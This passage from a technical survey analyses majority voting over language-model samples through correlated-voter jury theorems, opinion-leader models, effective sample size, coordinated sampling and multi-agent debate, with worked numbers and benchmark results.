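The finding that voting harmed most questions adds little to the fact that the vote got most of them wrong. For nearly all questions, Bahuguna had 64 samples or a few more, so a vote over 64 of them almost always had the same result, and its measured accuracy was 0 or 1. Voting then counts as harmful whenever the vote is wrong but at least one sample was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63.1% of questions. The correct answer had appeared and lost on 56.6% of all questions, and it had never appeared on most of the others the vote got wrong.

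The count also treats a fall from 3% to 0 the same as a fall from 47% to 0. The change in average accuracy matters more to someone who wants as many right answers as possible over a large collection of questions, and here it supports voting only weakly. On the 151 held-out test questions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both for one sample and for the vote. Llama's rose from 25.2% for one sample to 30.5% for the vote, but 25.2% is hardly better than guessing among four options.

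Bahuguna also calculated that average accuracy would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama if someone used the answer key to choose the best number of samples, from 1 to 64, for each question. These figures are too high because the same samples were used to choose the number and to measure the result. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates an improvement over a single sample of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, far more than voting over 64 samples on every question achieved. Most of the potential benefit therefore comes from knowing when to vote, which requires knowing which questions have a wrong modal answer.

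### Stronger models

Bahuguna tried to repeat the study with three reasoning models on paid services, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. Althoubi ran reasoning models on the same 198 questions, with eight samples each. Fewer than half of Qwen3-8B's samples were right on 47.0% of the questions with reasoning off and on 33.9% with it on, so a vote may well go wrong on about a third of the questions even with reasoning.

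Going from one sample to eight still raised average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, by 5.3 points for Althoubi's four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. On AIME, the gains were 9.2 and 4.7 points. Voting almost never produced a wrong answer to a question that the model mostly got right. This happened at most 0.2% of the time in every combination of model and benchmark. Eight samples are too few to show whether accuracy would decline with more, because the majority's accuracy falls slowly on questions that the model gets right just under half the time.

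For the strongest models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), voting mostly made no difference. The study compared the first of five samples with a vote over all five on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 answers and made none wrong, raising accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

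A small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like Bahuguna's models. Voting corrected 98 of its wrong answers and turned 58 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 3.9 points. Repeated samples from small models agreed on only 35% to 45% of questions, so voting could change more results, for better or worse.

When a frontier model missed a question, it usually chose the same wrong option all five times. On such questions p(x) is probably near 0, so more votes cannot help or do much harm. Five samples are too few to determine exactly how near 0 it is, because a model that is right 10% of the time on a question will still be wrong in all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. In a larger vote, the wrong answers would outnumber the occasional right one, lowering accuracy on that question by up to ten percentage points.

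## How much correlation a majority can tolerate

Condorcet's formula assumes that votes are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of a real group. Since the 1980s, economists and mathematicians have worked out when majority votes in large groups remain reliable without this assumption. Their reliability depends mainly on whether the correlation fades as the group grows.

### Correlation that fades as the group grows

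Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved a general theorem for large groups. For a vote between two answers, it has two conditions:

- Every voter is right with a probability that exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount.
- The average covariance between two voters' votes approaches zero as the group grows.

The probability of a correct majority then approaches 1. Pivato's theorem also covers plurality and many other voting rules. Ladha had shown in 1992 that majority votes between two answers succeed if the average covariance is small enough.

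The proof for two answers needs only the variance of the share of right votes. Let s be the voters' average accuracy, which is the expected share. The majority can be wrong only if the actual share is at least s − 1/2 below that. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity strays from its mean,

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ (variance of the share) / (s − 1/2)².

That variance has two parts. The first comes from the randomness of individual votes and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second is (n − 1)/n times the average covariance, so it disappears only if the average covariance does.

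This is plausible in a large society. Suppose each of 1,001 people has ten friends in the group, the votes of two friends have a covariance of 0.06, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The average covariance is 0.0006, and it would be lower in a larger group. Pivato proves that the condition holds when only people with a direct social link have correlated votes and the average number of links per person grows more slowly than the population.

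Samples pooled over questions do not meet this condition. All samples in a vote answer the same randomly drawn question, so every pair has the same covariance, Var(p(x)), regardless of the number of samples. If average accuracy is 0.7 and the covariance is 0.03, Chebyshev's bound on the probability of a wrong majority never falls below 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, however many samples are added. Holding the question fixed makes the covariance zero, but then Pivato's other condition requires p(x) to be above one half.

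### Correlation that stays the same

*Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the accuracy of a majority vote to approach 1 when votes are exchangeable. For samples from a language model, the condition is that p(x) is above one half on practically every question, which matches the earlier result for two possible answers.

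This result puts an upper limit on rho. If p(x) is between 1/2 and 1 on every question, the product (p(x) − 1/2)(1 − p(x)) is never negative, so its average is not negative either. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

Var(p(x)) ≤ (s − 1/2)(1 − s).

Dividing both sides by s(1 − s) turns this into a limit on the intraclass correlation:

rho ≤ 1 − 1/(2s).

| Average accuracy (s) | Highest rho compatible with a limiting accuracy of 1 |
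|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 |

If rho is one half or more, large majorities cannot approach certainty at any average accuracy below 1. For small models, the correlation can exceed the limit even on easy benchmarks. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 79% and a correlation of 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The limit at that accuracy is 0.37.

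A correlation below the limit does not guarantee that the majority's accuracy approaches 1. On the same benchmark, the larger Llama model in Bay and Yearick's logs had a correlation of 0.41, below the limit of 0.46 for its accuracy, yet the majority's accuracy levelled off at 97%. Peleg and Zamir prove that, for imperfect voters, no combination of average accuracy and variance is enough to guarantee that the majority's accuracy approaches 1.

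One of their counterexamples alternates blocks of independent voters with blocks of voters who all cast the same vote. The blocks grow so quickly that each time a block of identical votes ends, those votes make up a majority of all votes so far. If they are wrong, the majority is wrong at that point, although independent voters outnumber the others again by the end of the next block. The majority's accuracy therefore does not converge to 1.

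### Votes drawn from an urn

Pivato recounts that Berg used an urn model in 1993 to study one kind of lasting correlation. Suppose an urn holds 21 balls marked "right" and 9 marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes as it is marked, and returns it with five more of the same kind. The first voter is right with probability 0.7. The second is right with probability 26/35 if the first was right and 21/35 if the first was wrong. The difference, 1/7, is the correlation between any two votes.

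As the voting continues, the share of "right" balls settles at a level that varies between runs. These levels follow a beta distribution, and the number of right votes among n follows a beta-binomial distribution. With these starting numbers, the share settles above one half in about 86% of runs, so a majority vote among very many voters is right about 86% of the time. That is better than a single voter but well short of certainty.

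Early votes influence later ones in the urn, but samples from a language model do not influence each other. Yet if p(x) followed the same beta distribution over questions, every pattern of right and wrong votes would have the same probability as in the urn, so we could not tell the two processes apart from a record of which votes were right.

### Small groups with equal correlations

Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, use a model of small groups that goes back to Kaniovski's papers of 2009 and 2010. Every voter is right with the same probability p, and every pair of votes has the same correlation c. The model also sets all higher-order correlations to zero, which means that three or more votes have nothing in common beyond what their pairwise correlations imply. The probability of a correct majority is then

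P(n) − (1/2) · (n − 1) · c · (p − 1/2) · P′(n),

where P(n) is Condorcet's formula and P′(n) is its rate of change as p increases. That rate is positive, so a positive correlation always makes the majority of a competent group less reliable.

For three voters, the loss is 3c · p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Going from one voter to three independent voters gains p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so three correlated voters beat one only if c is below 1/3, whatever p is. This is why a majority of three did slightly worse than a single sample in the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.375.

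The model cannot describe large groups unless c is small, because some outcomes would have negative probabilities if c were above 2/(n − 1). At the pooled correlation of 0.40 in Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 log, it could describe at most five samples. This restriction comes from setting the higher-order correlations to zero. Kaniovski and Zaigraev attribute it to exchangeability, but samples pooled over questions are exchangeable and can have any correlation from 0 to 1 in a vote of any size.

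Those correlations can make a large difference. Suppose a model has accuracy 0.8 on seven questions out of eight and always gets the eighth wrong. Its average accuracy is 0.7 and rho is 1/3. The small-group formula predicts that a majority of three would be right 70% of the time, the same as one sample. The actual probability is 7/8 × 0.896 = 0.784, the same as for three independent votes with accuracy 0.7. *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski, 2009) proves that juries of any size can have vote distributions for which the majority's reliability does not depend on the pairwise correlation.

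### The effective number of samples

A common way to express correlation is to ask how many independent samples a set of correlated samples is worth. Let K be the number of right answers among n samples on a randomly drawn question. Each sample contributes s(1 − s) to the variance of K, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rho · s(1 − s). The share of right answers, K/n, therefore has variance

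s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1) · rho] / n.

With m independent samples, the variance would be s(1 − s)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of samples:

n / [1 + (n − 1) · rho].

If the correlation between any two samples is rho, then n samples are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)rho) independent ones, which approaches 1/rho as n grows. If rho is 0.1, ten samples are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and no number of samples is equivalent to more than ten. Bay and Yearick take the formula from survey statistics, where it applies to interviews with several members of one household, who reveal less about a country than the same number of strangers would.

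The effective number measures how precisely K/n estimates the model's average accuracy. In Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 log, 256 samples on one randomly chosen problem estimate that average only about as precisely as 2.5 independent samples would. The same 256 samples estimate p(x) on that problem about as precisely as 217 independent samples would, because the relevant correlation is then the one within a question, which is 0.0007.

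Spreading samples over many questions therefore gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy. With rho at 0.4, one sample on each of 1,000 questions gives as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent samples, while ten samples on each of 100 questions match only about 217.

The effective number does not show how reliable a majority is. It describes how far the share of right votes tends to be from its average, whereas a majority vote depends only on which side of one half the share falls. The following two models both have an average accuracy of 0.7, a variance of p(x) of 0.03, and a rho of 0.03/0.21 = 1/7:

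- Model A has accuracy 0.55 on 4/7 of the questions and 0.9 on the other 3/7.
- Model B has accuracy 0.4 on 1/4 of the questions and 0.8 on the other 3/4.

| Samples | Effective number | Majority right, A | Majority right, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.745 | 0.760 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 0.790 | 0.803 |
| 101 | 6.6 | 0.911 | 0.755 |
| Limit | 7 | 1 | 0.750 |

Both models have the same effective number in every row, but model A is competent on every question, so its majority accuracy approaches 1. Model B is incompetent on a quarter of the questions, so its majority accuracy peaks at eleven samples and then falls towards 0.75. Treating the effective number as a jury of seven independent voters, each with accuracy 0.7, would give a majority accuracy of 0.874, which is wrong for both models.

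In Model A, a majority also becomes nearly certain to be right even though the average covariance does not vanish, so Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The hundredth sample is still useful for voting, even though the effective number approaches seven. On a question where p(x) is 0.55, a majority vote over 101 samples is right about 84% of the time, compared with 63% for eleven samples.

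Bay and Yearick use the effective number only to estimate accuracy. Yu and colleagues also use it to decide how many samples to put to a vote. Choosing a sample count this way can work only if we also know something about how p(x) varies.

### A limit from the bell curve

One way to supply the missing information is to assume a shape for the distribution of p(x). Li and Hai do this with a Gaussian one-factor model, which gives each vote a hidden score made up of two independent parts that both follow a standard bell curve:

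score = √L · W + √(1 − L) · e.

All the votes share W, while each vote has its own e, and L is the latent correlation between two votes. A vote is right if its score is below a cutoff, which is set so that each vote is right with probability s. The cutoff is therefore Φ⁻¹(s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

Once W is fixed, the votes are independent, and each is right with probability

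Φ([Φ⁻¹(s) − √L · W] / √(1 − L)).

This is above one half exactly when √L · W is below the cutoff. A very large majority is right in those cases and wrong in the others, so its probability of error approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(s) / √L).

For s = 0.8, the cutoff is about 0.842. If the latent correlation L is 0.5, dividing the cutoff by √0.5 gives 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 0.12. Adding samples without limit lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.12. If L is 0.84, the mean that Li and Hai measured between resamples of one model, the error would fall only to 0.18.

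The formula assumes two possible answers, the same average accuracy for every vote, and a single shared influence, W, that follows a bell curve. When the votes are samples from one model, W is the difficulty of the question. Because a bell curve has no upper end, some questions are always hard enough to push p(x) below one half. The limiting accuracy is therefore below 1 whenever L is above zero and s is below 1. With s = 0.8 and L = 0.5, the ordinary correlation is about 0.29. Certainty becomes impossible for every distribution only above a correlation of 0.375, but the bell curve already gives a limiting error of 12% at 0.29.

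For an average accuracy of 0.7 and a rho of 1/7, the Gaussian model and the beta distribution in the urn example both give a limiting accuracy of about 0.86. Both spread p(x) smoothly over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas models A and B each have only two levels of accuracy. Their agreement is reassuring only if accuracy also varies smoothly across real questions.

### When one correlation predicts well

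Yu and colleagues drew 32 samples from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each of several hundred GSM8K questions. They fitted a beta-binomial distribution to each model's results, using only the average accuracy and the correlation, and predicted how often a majority of the 32 samples would be right. A question counted as right if more than half of its samples were right, and a tie got half credit.

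| Model | Actual | Predicted if all votes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 20.6% |

The beta-binomial predictions were within 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points of the actual figures when the model was fitted and checked on the same data. In a stricter test, Yu and colleagues estimated the model's two parameters from four samples per question on half of the questions, then predicted the 32-sample vote on the other half. These predictions were off by 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 points for the formula that assumes independence.

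High correlations probably help make these predictions accurate. For Qwen, an average accuracy of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.59 give a U-shaped beta distribution, with p(x) close to 0 or 1 for most questions. Only about 6% of questions have a p(x) between 0.4 and 0.6, so a small error in the assumed shape moves few questions across one half. A model with many questions near one half would be harder to predict, as would a benchmark that mixed two very different kinds of question.

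Yu and colleagues also used the effective number to choose how many samples to draw. Their rule estimates the correlation from four samples per question and stops where one more sample would add less than 0.025 to the effective number. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, the rule gave between four and ten samples and kept 96% to 103% of the accuracy of a 32-sample vote. This is a weak test because voting helped so little. Qwen's average accuracy with a single sample was about 97% of its accuracy with a 32-sample vote.

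Another of their experiments shows that lowering the correlation does not always improve the vote. They gave each of eight samples a different prompt template, with instructions such as to use algebra or to make an estimate. Across five models and twelve benchmarks, this lowered the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations, by 16% on average over all 60. Majority accuracy changed only slightly, and in some cases it fell. A new template can lower the correlation by making the model less consistent on questions it used to get right.

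### Draws that avoid repeating each other

Independent samples can never have a negative correlation across questions, but a program can coordinate its draws so that votes on one question are negatively correlated. One method is arithmetic sampling. All the texts a model could produce can be laid out along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability. Ordinary sampling picks n random points on the line independently. Arithmetic sampling picks one point at random and spaces the others evenly from it, wrapping around at the end. Each sample is still right with probability p(x), but two samples are less likely to land close together.

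Two results on human groups favour negative correlation between votes, but both assume competent voters. Peleg and Zamir prove that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, if the covariances are zero or negative and the voters' average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin. Pivato writes that a group cannot have "too much" anticorrelation, and suggests encouraging it through a free press and exposure to opposing opinions.

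In the best case for arithmetic sampling, all the texts that end in the correct answer lie side by side on the line. The number of correct votes is then always n · p(x), rounded up or down. With eleven samples and p(x) = 0.55, six or seven votes are correct, so the majority is always right, compared with 63% of the time for independent samples. With p(x) = 0.45, only four or five are correct, so the majority is always wrong, while a majority of independent samples would still be right 37% of the time.

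Coordinated draws therefore let a majority vote reach its limiting accuracy with fewer samples, but they don't change that limit. With eleven samples, even spacing would raise the majority's accuracy from 0.790 to 1 for model A and lower it from 0.803 to 0.750 for model B.

Even spacing also does little to reduce the correlation across questions. The average correlation among n votes cannot be below −1/(n − 1), because the variance of their sum would then be negative. For eleven samples, this minimum is −0.1. If differences in difficulty alone produce a correlation of 0.40, then by Bay and Yearick's identity the pooled correlation would still be at least 0.40 + 0.60 × (−0.1) = 0.34.

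The gain in practice is probably smaller than in the best case. When solutions are long, a huge number of different texts can reach the same answer, and these texts are scattered over the whole line. Even spacing ensures variety in the opening words, but it balances the final answers only to the extent that the opening words predict them. The best case is most realistic for one-word verdicts, where the first token is the answer. But then a user who can see the model's token probabilities can read the probability of each verdict without drawing any samples.

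## Opinion leaders and other shared influences on the votes

Votes can be correlated because questions differ in difficulty, and also because voters share an influence, such as a newspaper editorial whose verdict they copy. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied majorities whose members depend on one another. Jury theorists now commonly use one of their models, in which voters sometimes follow an opinion leader. An answer suggested in the prompt can act as an opinion leader for samples from a language model.

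### The model and its threshold

An opinion leader, who does not vote, picks one of two answers. Each voter copies the leader with probability pi, and otherwise uses their own judgement, which is right with probability p. Voters decide independently whether to copy, and their own judgements are also independent. Boland and colleagues assumed that the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that Spiekermann and Goodin later dropped that assumption and found the point at which Condorcet's conclusion fails.

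That point follows from two cases:

- If the leader is right, each voter is right with probability pi + (1 − pi)p.
- If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying, which gives (1 − pi)p.

Suppose p is above one half. The first probability is then above one half as well, so a large majority is almost certainly right whenever the leader is. A large majority survives a wrong leader only if (1 − pi)p is also above one half, which means

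pi < 1 − 1/(2p).

Below this threshold, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as voters are added. Above it, the majority sides with the leader even when the leader is wrong, so its accuracy approaches the leader's.

For p = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.286. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right 56% of the time with pi = 0.2 and 42% of the time with pi = 0.4. The table gives the majority's accuracy when the leader is also right 70% of the time.

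| Voters | pi = 0 | pi = 0.2 | pi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.878 | 0.783 |
| 101 | above 0.9999 | about 0.97 | about 0.72 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |

With pi = 0.4, accuracy peaks at 0.784 with nine voters and declines as more are added. The same happened with the mixture of easy and hard questions, because the leader's choice gives every voter one of two accuracies, just as the question's difficulty did.

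The threshold is never above one half, even for nearly perfect voters, and it is close to zero for voters who are barely competent. At p = 0.55 it is 0.09. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, use this to show that a more accurate leader can make a group less reliable, because people listen more to someone with a good record. In their example, voters with p = 0.55 have a 0.20 probability of following a leader who is right 80% of the time, and a 0.05 probability of following one who is right 60% of the time. Only the first probability is above the threshold. The better leader still helps small groups. By the formulas above, the two groups are about equally reliable at 101 voters, but at 399 voters the group with the better leader is right about 80% of the time and the other about 93%.

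### How small a correlation is enough

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the leader's influence into a correlation. A voter's chance of being right is pi higher when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. If q is the leader's accuracy, the variance of that chance is pi² · q(1 − q), and this is also the covariance of any two votes. When the leader and the voters are equally accurate, a single vote has variance p(1 − p), which equals q(1 − q), so

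rho = pi².

At p = 0.7, the threshold of 0.286 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08. With an opinion leader, the majority can no longer approach certainty once the correlation exceeds that level. The earlier limit on rho for an average accuracy of 0.7 was 0.29, the highest correlation at which some distribution of accuracies would still let the majority approach certainty.

If the leader's accuracy differs from the voters', the formula becomes

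rho = pi² · q(1 − q) / [s(1 − s)], where s = pi · q + (1 − pi)p.

Here s is a voter's overall accuracy. Suppose voters with p = 0.7 have a 0.4 probability of copying a leader who is right 95% of the time. Their votes have a correlation of only 0.05, because the leader is rarely wrong. If the leader's accuracy is instead 0.7 and the probability of copying is 0.2, the correlation is 0.04. The correlations are almost equal, but as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 0.95 in the first group and 1 in the second.

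### Leaders and votes among several answers

Karge and colleagues extended the threshold to votes among k alternatives, with voters who may differ in competence and may each approve more than one alternative. In place of p, they use a margin d. On their own judgement, voters must on average be more likely to approve the correct alternative than any other, by at least d. The worst case is a wrong leader who backs the strongest rival. The correct alternative then keeps a lead of d(1 − pi) from voters who judge for themselves, while the rival gains pi from those who copy. The correct alternative stays ahead if

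pi < d/(1 + d).

With two answers and one vote each, d is 2p − 1, and the condition reduces to the earlier threshold. It also applies to plurality votes over samples. In the earlier example, where the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, the threshold is 1/6. A correct answer that wins only because the errors are scattered is easy to overturn, since a leader can concentrate votes on a single wrong answer.

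They also prove a bound for a finite number of voters. The probability that the correct alternative wins is at least

1 − (k − 1) · [q · exp(−n · d²(1 − pi)²/2) + (1 − q) · exp(−n · (d(1 − pi) − pi)²/2)].

The two terms in the square brackets correspond to the cases where the leader is right and where the leader is wrong. Karge's worked example has 100 voters, five alternatives, a margin of 0.3, pi = 0.1 and a leader who is right half the time. Although pi is well below the threshold of 0.23, the bound guarantees a correct result with a probability of only 0.48. Most of the shortfall comes from the case where the leader is wrong, which reduces the lead from 0.27 to 0.17. The bound rises to 0.89 with 200 voters and above 0.99 with 500. It is a worst-case bound, so the actual probability may be much higher.

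### Can voters defer to a leader and remain independent?

The philosopher John Rawls thought that simple probabilistic arguments such as Condorcet's do not apply to real voters, because discussion influences their views. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, replied that a shared influence does not settle whether votes are independent. Voters can defer to the same person and still meet the theorem's independence condition, which concerns only whether they are right. His main example gives these probabilities for two voters:

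| | Both voters right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In Estlund's example, an opinion leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters are each right 60% of the time and agree with the leader 60% of the time. Both voters are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6², so whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. Estlund compares them with voters who judge independently of the leader and are right 55% of the time, and concludes that deference can make individuals more accurate without the group losing the benefit of independence.

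He does not defend blind deference. A voter who agrees with the leader in a random seven cases out of ten generally violates independence. Voters have to "add some wisdom" by doing better than chance at recognising when the leader is wrong.

The arithmetic of the example is correct, but the votes are independent only because two effects cancel out. The voters tend to make their mistakes in different cases when the leader is right, and they always vote alike when the leader is wrong. Estlund concedes that such a balance would be odd in real life, and offers another example in which, he says, the votes are independent whether the leader is right or wrong, and also overall. But by his own figures, the votes are not independent when the leader is wrong. Each voter is then right half the time, so independent votes would both be right 25% of the time, but the figures give 23.75%.

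If an opinion leader is right with probability q, each voter is right with probability a when the leader is right and b when the leader is wrong, and the voters are independent in both cases, then the overall covariance between any two votes is q(1 − q)(a − b)². When q is strictly between 0 and 1, the covariance is zero only if a equals b, so that voters are equally accurate whether the leader is right or wrong.

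Estlund also gives a test for whether a leader's influence makes votes dependent. By this test, the influence does not itself violate independence if voters agree with the leader at least half the time and are right at least as often as they agree. Voters in the opinion-leader model with p = q = 0.7 and pi = 0.2 pass, since they agree with the leader 66.4% of the time and are right 70% of the time. But their votes still have a correlation of 0.04, which comes entirely from the leader.

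In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) find it more plausible to assume that voters are right independently of one another than that they hold their opinions independently. But they say that even the first, weaker assumption lacks a convincing causal justification. In one of Cato and Inoue's models, rational voters who know that a leader is more accurate than they are always follow the leader, so the majority is exactly as accurate as the leader, however many voters there are.

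The cancellation cannot occur with ordinary samples from a language model. Once the question and the leader's answer are fixed, the samples are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in another less likely. If a shared influence is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the samples are more accurate when it is right, their errors are positively correlated for a user who does not know whether it is right.

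### What can lead the samples

Suppose a prompt ends with the remark that a colleague thinks the answer is B. The remark changes p(x), but the samples are still independent because they all start from the same text. If the model was right with probability 0.7 on a yes-or-no question and adopts the suggestion with probability 0.4, a correct suggestion raises p(x) to 0.82 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.42. A majority of 101 samples would almost never be wrong without a suggestion, but with the wrong suggestion it is right only about 5% of the time.

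Suppose a program picks the suggested answer at random and picks the right one 70% of the time. As with randomly chosen wordings, the result depends on whether the samples share the draw. The majority vote of a large batch is almost always right if each sample gets its own suggestion, but it is right only 70% of the time if the whole batch gets one suggestion, because a wrong suggestion then pushes every sample toward the same wrong answer.

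A shared opening can do the same without anyone suggesting an answer. To save computation, a program might generate the first few paragraphs of a solution once and continue them many times. Suppose three quarters of openings set the problem up correctly and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest lead to it only 10% of the time. A sample that generates its own opening is right with probability 0.7. If many samples continue one randomly chosen opening, the correlation between any two of them being right is 0.57, and their majority vote is right only 75% of the time. With three separate openings and a hundred continuations of each, the majority vote is right about 84% of the time. With just eleven samples that each generate their own opening, it is right 92% of the time.

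This influence fits the leader model even though no continuation copies anything. Any shared influence with two settings, one giving the samples accuracy a and the other a lower accuracy b, behaves like a leader with pi = a − b. For the openings, pi is 0.8, and the "own judgement" is right half the time. The threshold condition is then that b is above one half.

Sharing an opening can also help. If only 40% of openings were good, p(x) would be 0.42 and a large vote over separate samples would almost always be wrong, while a vote over continuations of one opening would be right 40% of the time. A strong shared influence keeps the vote's accuracy close to that of a single sample, which limits both the benefit and the harm of voting.

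An earlier answer becomes an opinion leader when a user asks the same question again in the same conversation, because the model then reads its previous answer as part of the prompt. Suppose each later answer copies the first with probability pi and is otherwise a fresh attempt. The first answer is a sample from the same model on the same question, so it and the later answers are equally accurate, as Boland and colleagues assumed, and rho = pi² holds exactly for that question. On a two-answer question with p(x) = 0.7, if later answers copied the first 40% of the time, a majority vote over even a thousand of them would be correct only about 70% of the time. Starting a new conversation for every sample prevents this copying.

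### Copies that read one another

When voters influence one another, the effect can be similar to that of a single leader, even if there is none. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) models voters who repeatedly copy a randomly chosen person, except for a few committed people who never change their minds. If everybody can meet everybody else, the number of right votes eventually follows the beta-binomial distribution of the urn model. With three committed people on the right side and two on the wrong side, each voter is right 60% of the time in the long run, and the majority of a very large group is right 68.75% of the time. The majority does better than one voter, but its accuracy would approach 100% if the voters copied only the five committed people and not each other.

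Their later paper, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), adds voters who sometimes adopt the opposite of the view they meet. In a very large group, any lasting tendency to do this lowers the accuracy of both individuals and the majority to one half. In their simulations, networks dominated by a few well-connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly interacted with their neighbours.

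Several copies of one language model can exchange answers in the same way, a method called multi-agent debate. Each copy, or agent, answers a question, reads other agents' answers, and answers again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a plain vote over the first answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks whose subjects included arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

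| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote over first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, debate undid part of the gain from voting, and for Qwen five rounds undid all of it. Results varied by subject. Two rounds raised Qwen's accuracy on common-sense questions from 83.0% with the plain vote to 85.7%, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99% to 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may be better at judging which of the other answers to trust.

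Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with another urn-like model. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. If five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, each is right 70% of the time. Their five answers then add an average of 3.5 to the right answer's weight, which makes it 10.5 out of 15, or 70% again. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's accuracy is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays constant across rounds. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy was also roughly flat from round to round.

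The majority vote can become less accurate even if each agent's accuracy stays constant. All five agents read the same answers, so their weights move up or down together and their next votes are correlated. In the example, the majority is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% after one round. With starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which make the agents easier to sway, it would fall to 78.0%. However, the model cannot explain the arithmetic results. Random copying should leave the vote at least about as accurate as a single agent, which was right 81% of the time, so the fall to 67% suggests that reading other answers also made the agents worse at arithmetic.

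One of their variants closely resembles the opinion-leader model, with the previous round's majority as the leader. Each agent adopts the majority's answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise produces a new one. For Qwen, this raised average accuracy after two rounds to 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote's 76.9%. Average accuracy reached 82% to 84% only when agents had to keep a correct answer once they found it, which requires an answer key.

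### Estimating pi

A tester can measure pi for a suggestion in the prompt without knowing the right answer, by asking a yes-or-no question many times with a prompt that suggests "yes" and equally many times with one that suggests "no". Under the leader model, the share of "yes" answers in the first set minus the share in the second estimates pi. With 400 samples in each set, the 95% margin of error is at most about seven percentage points.

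A third set of answers, sampled without any suggestion, tests whether a single copying probability pi fits. Suppose "yes" gets 70% of the answers with no suggestion, 82% when the prompt suggests "yes" and 42% when it suggests "no". The "yes" suggestion changed 12 of the 30 percentage points that had been "no", and the "no" suggestion changed 28 of the 70 that had been "yes". Both shares are 40%, so a pi of 0.4 fits both. If the shares differed widely, the language model would be giving more weight to one suggestion than to the other, and one value of pi would not describe both.

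Measuring an influence that a user cannot set by hand, such as a randomly drawn opening, requires repeated batches on the same question. If the share of "yes" answers varies between batches by more than the binomial formula predicts, the excess gives the covariance between votes in a batch. In the leader model, this covariance is pi² · q(1 − q), where q is how often the influence is right. Since q(1 − q) is at most one quarter, pi must be at least twice the square root of the covariance, even if q is unknown.

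It would be a mistake to estimate pi by taking the square root of a correlation measured across many questions. Bay and Yearick's pooled correlation of 0.40 would give a pi of 0.63, although the samples in their log had no leader. Their within-question correlation of 0.0007 gives a pi of about 0.026, assuming equal accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a pi that small could stop a majority vote over many samples from approaching certainty only if p(x) were between 0.5 and about 0.514.

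## What the votes reveal without an answer key

Even without an answer key, the split of votes on a question can be evidence about the answer. The strength of that evidence depends on the model's accuracy on such questions, which the user has to learn from a source other than the votes.

### If the user knows p

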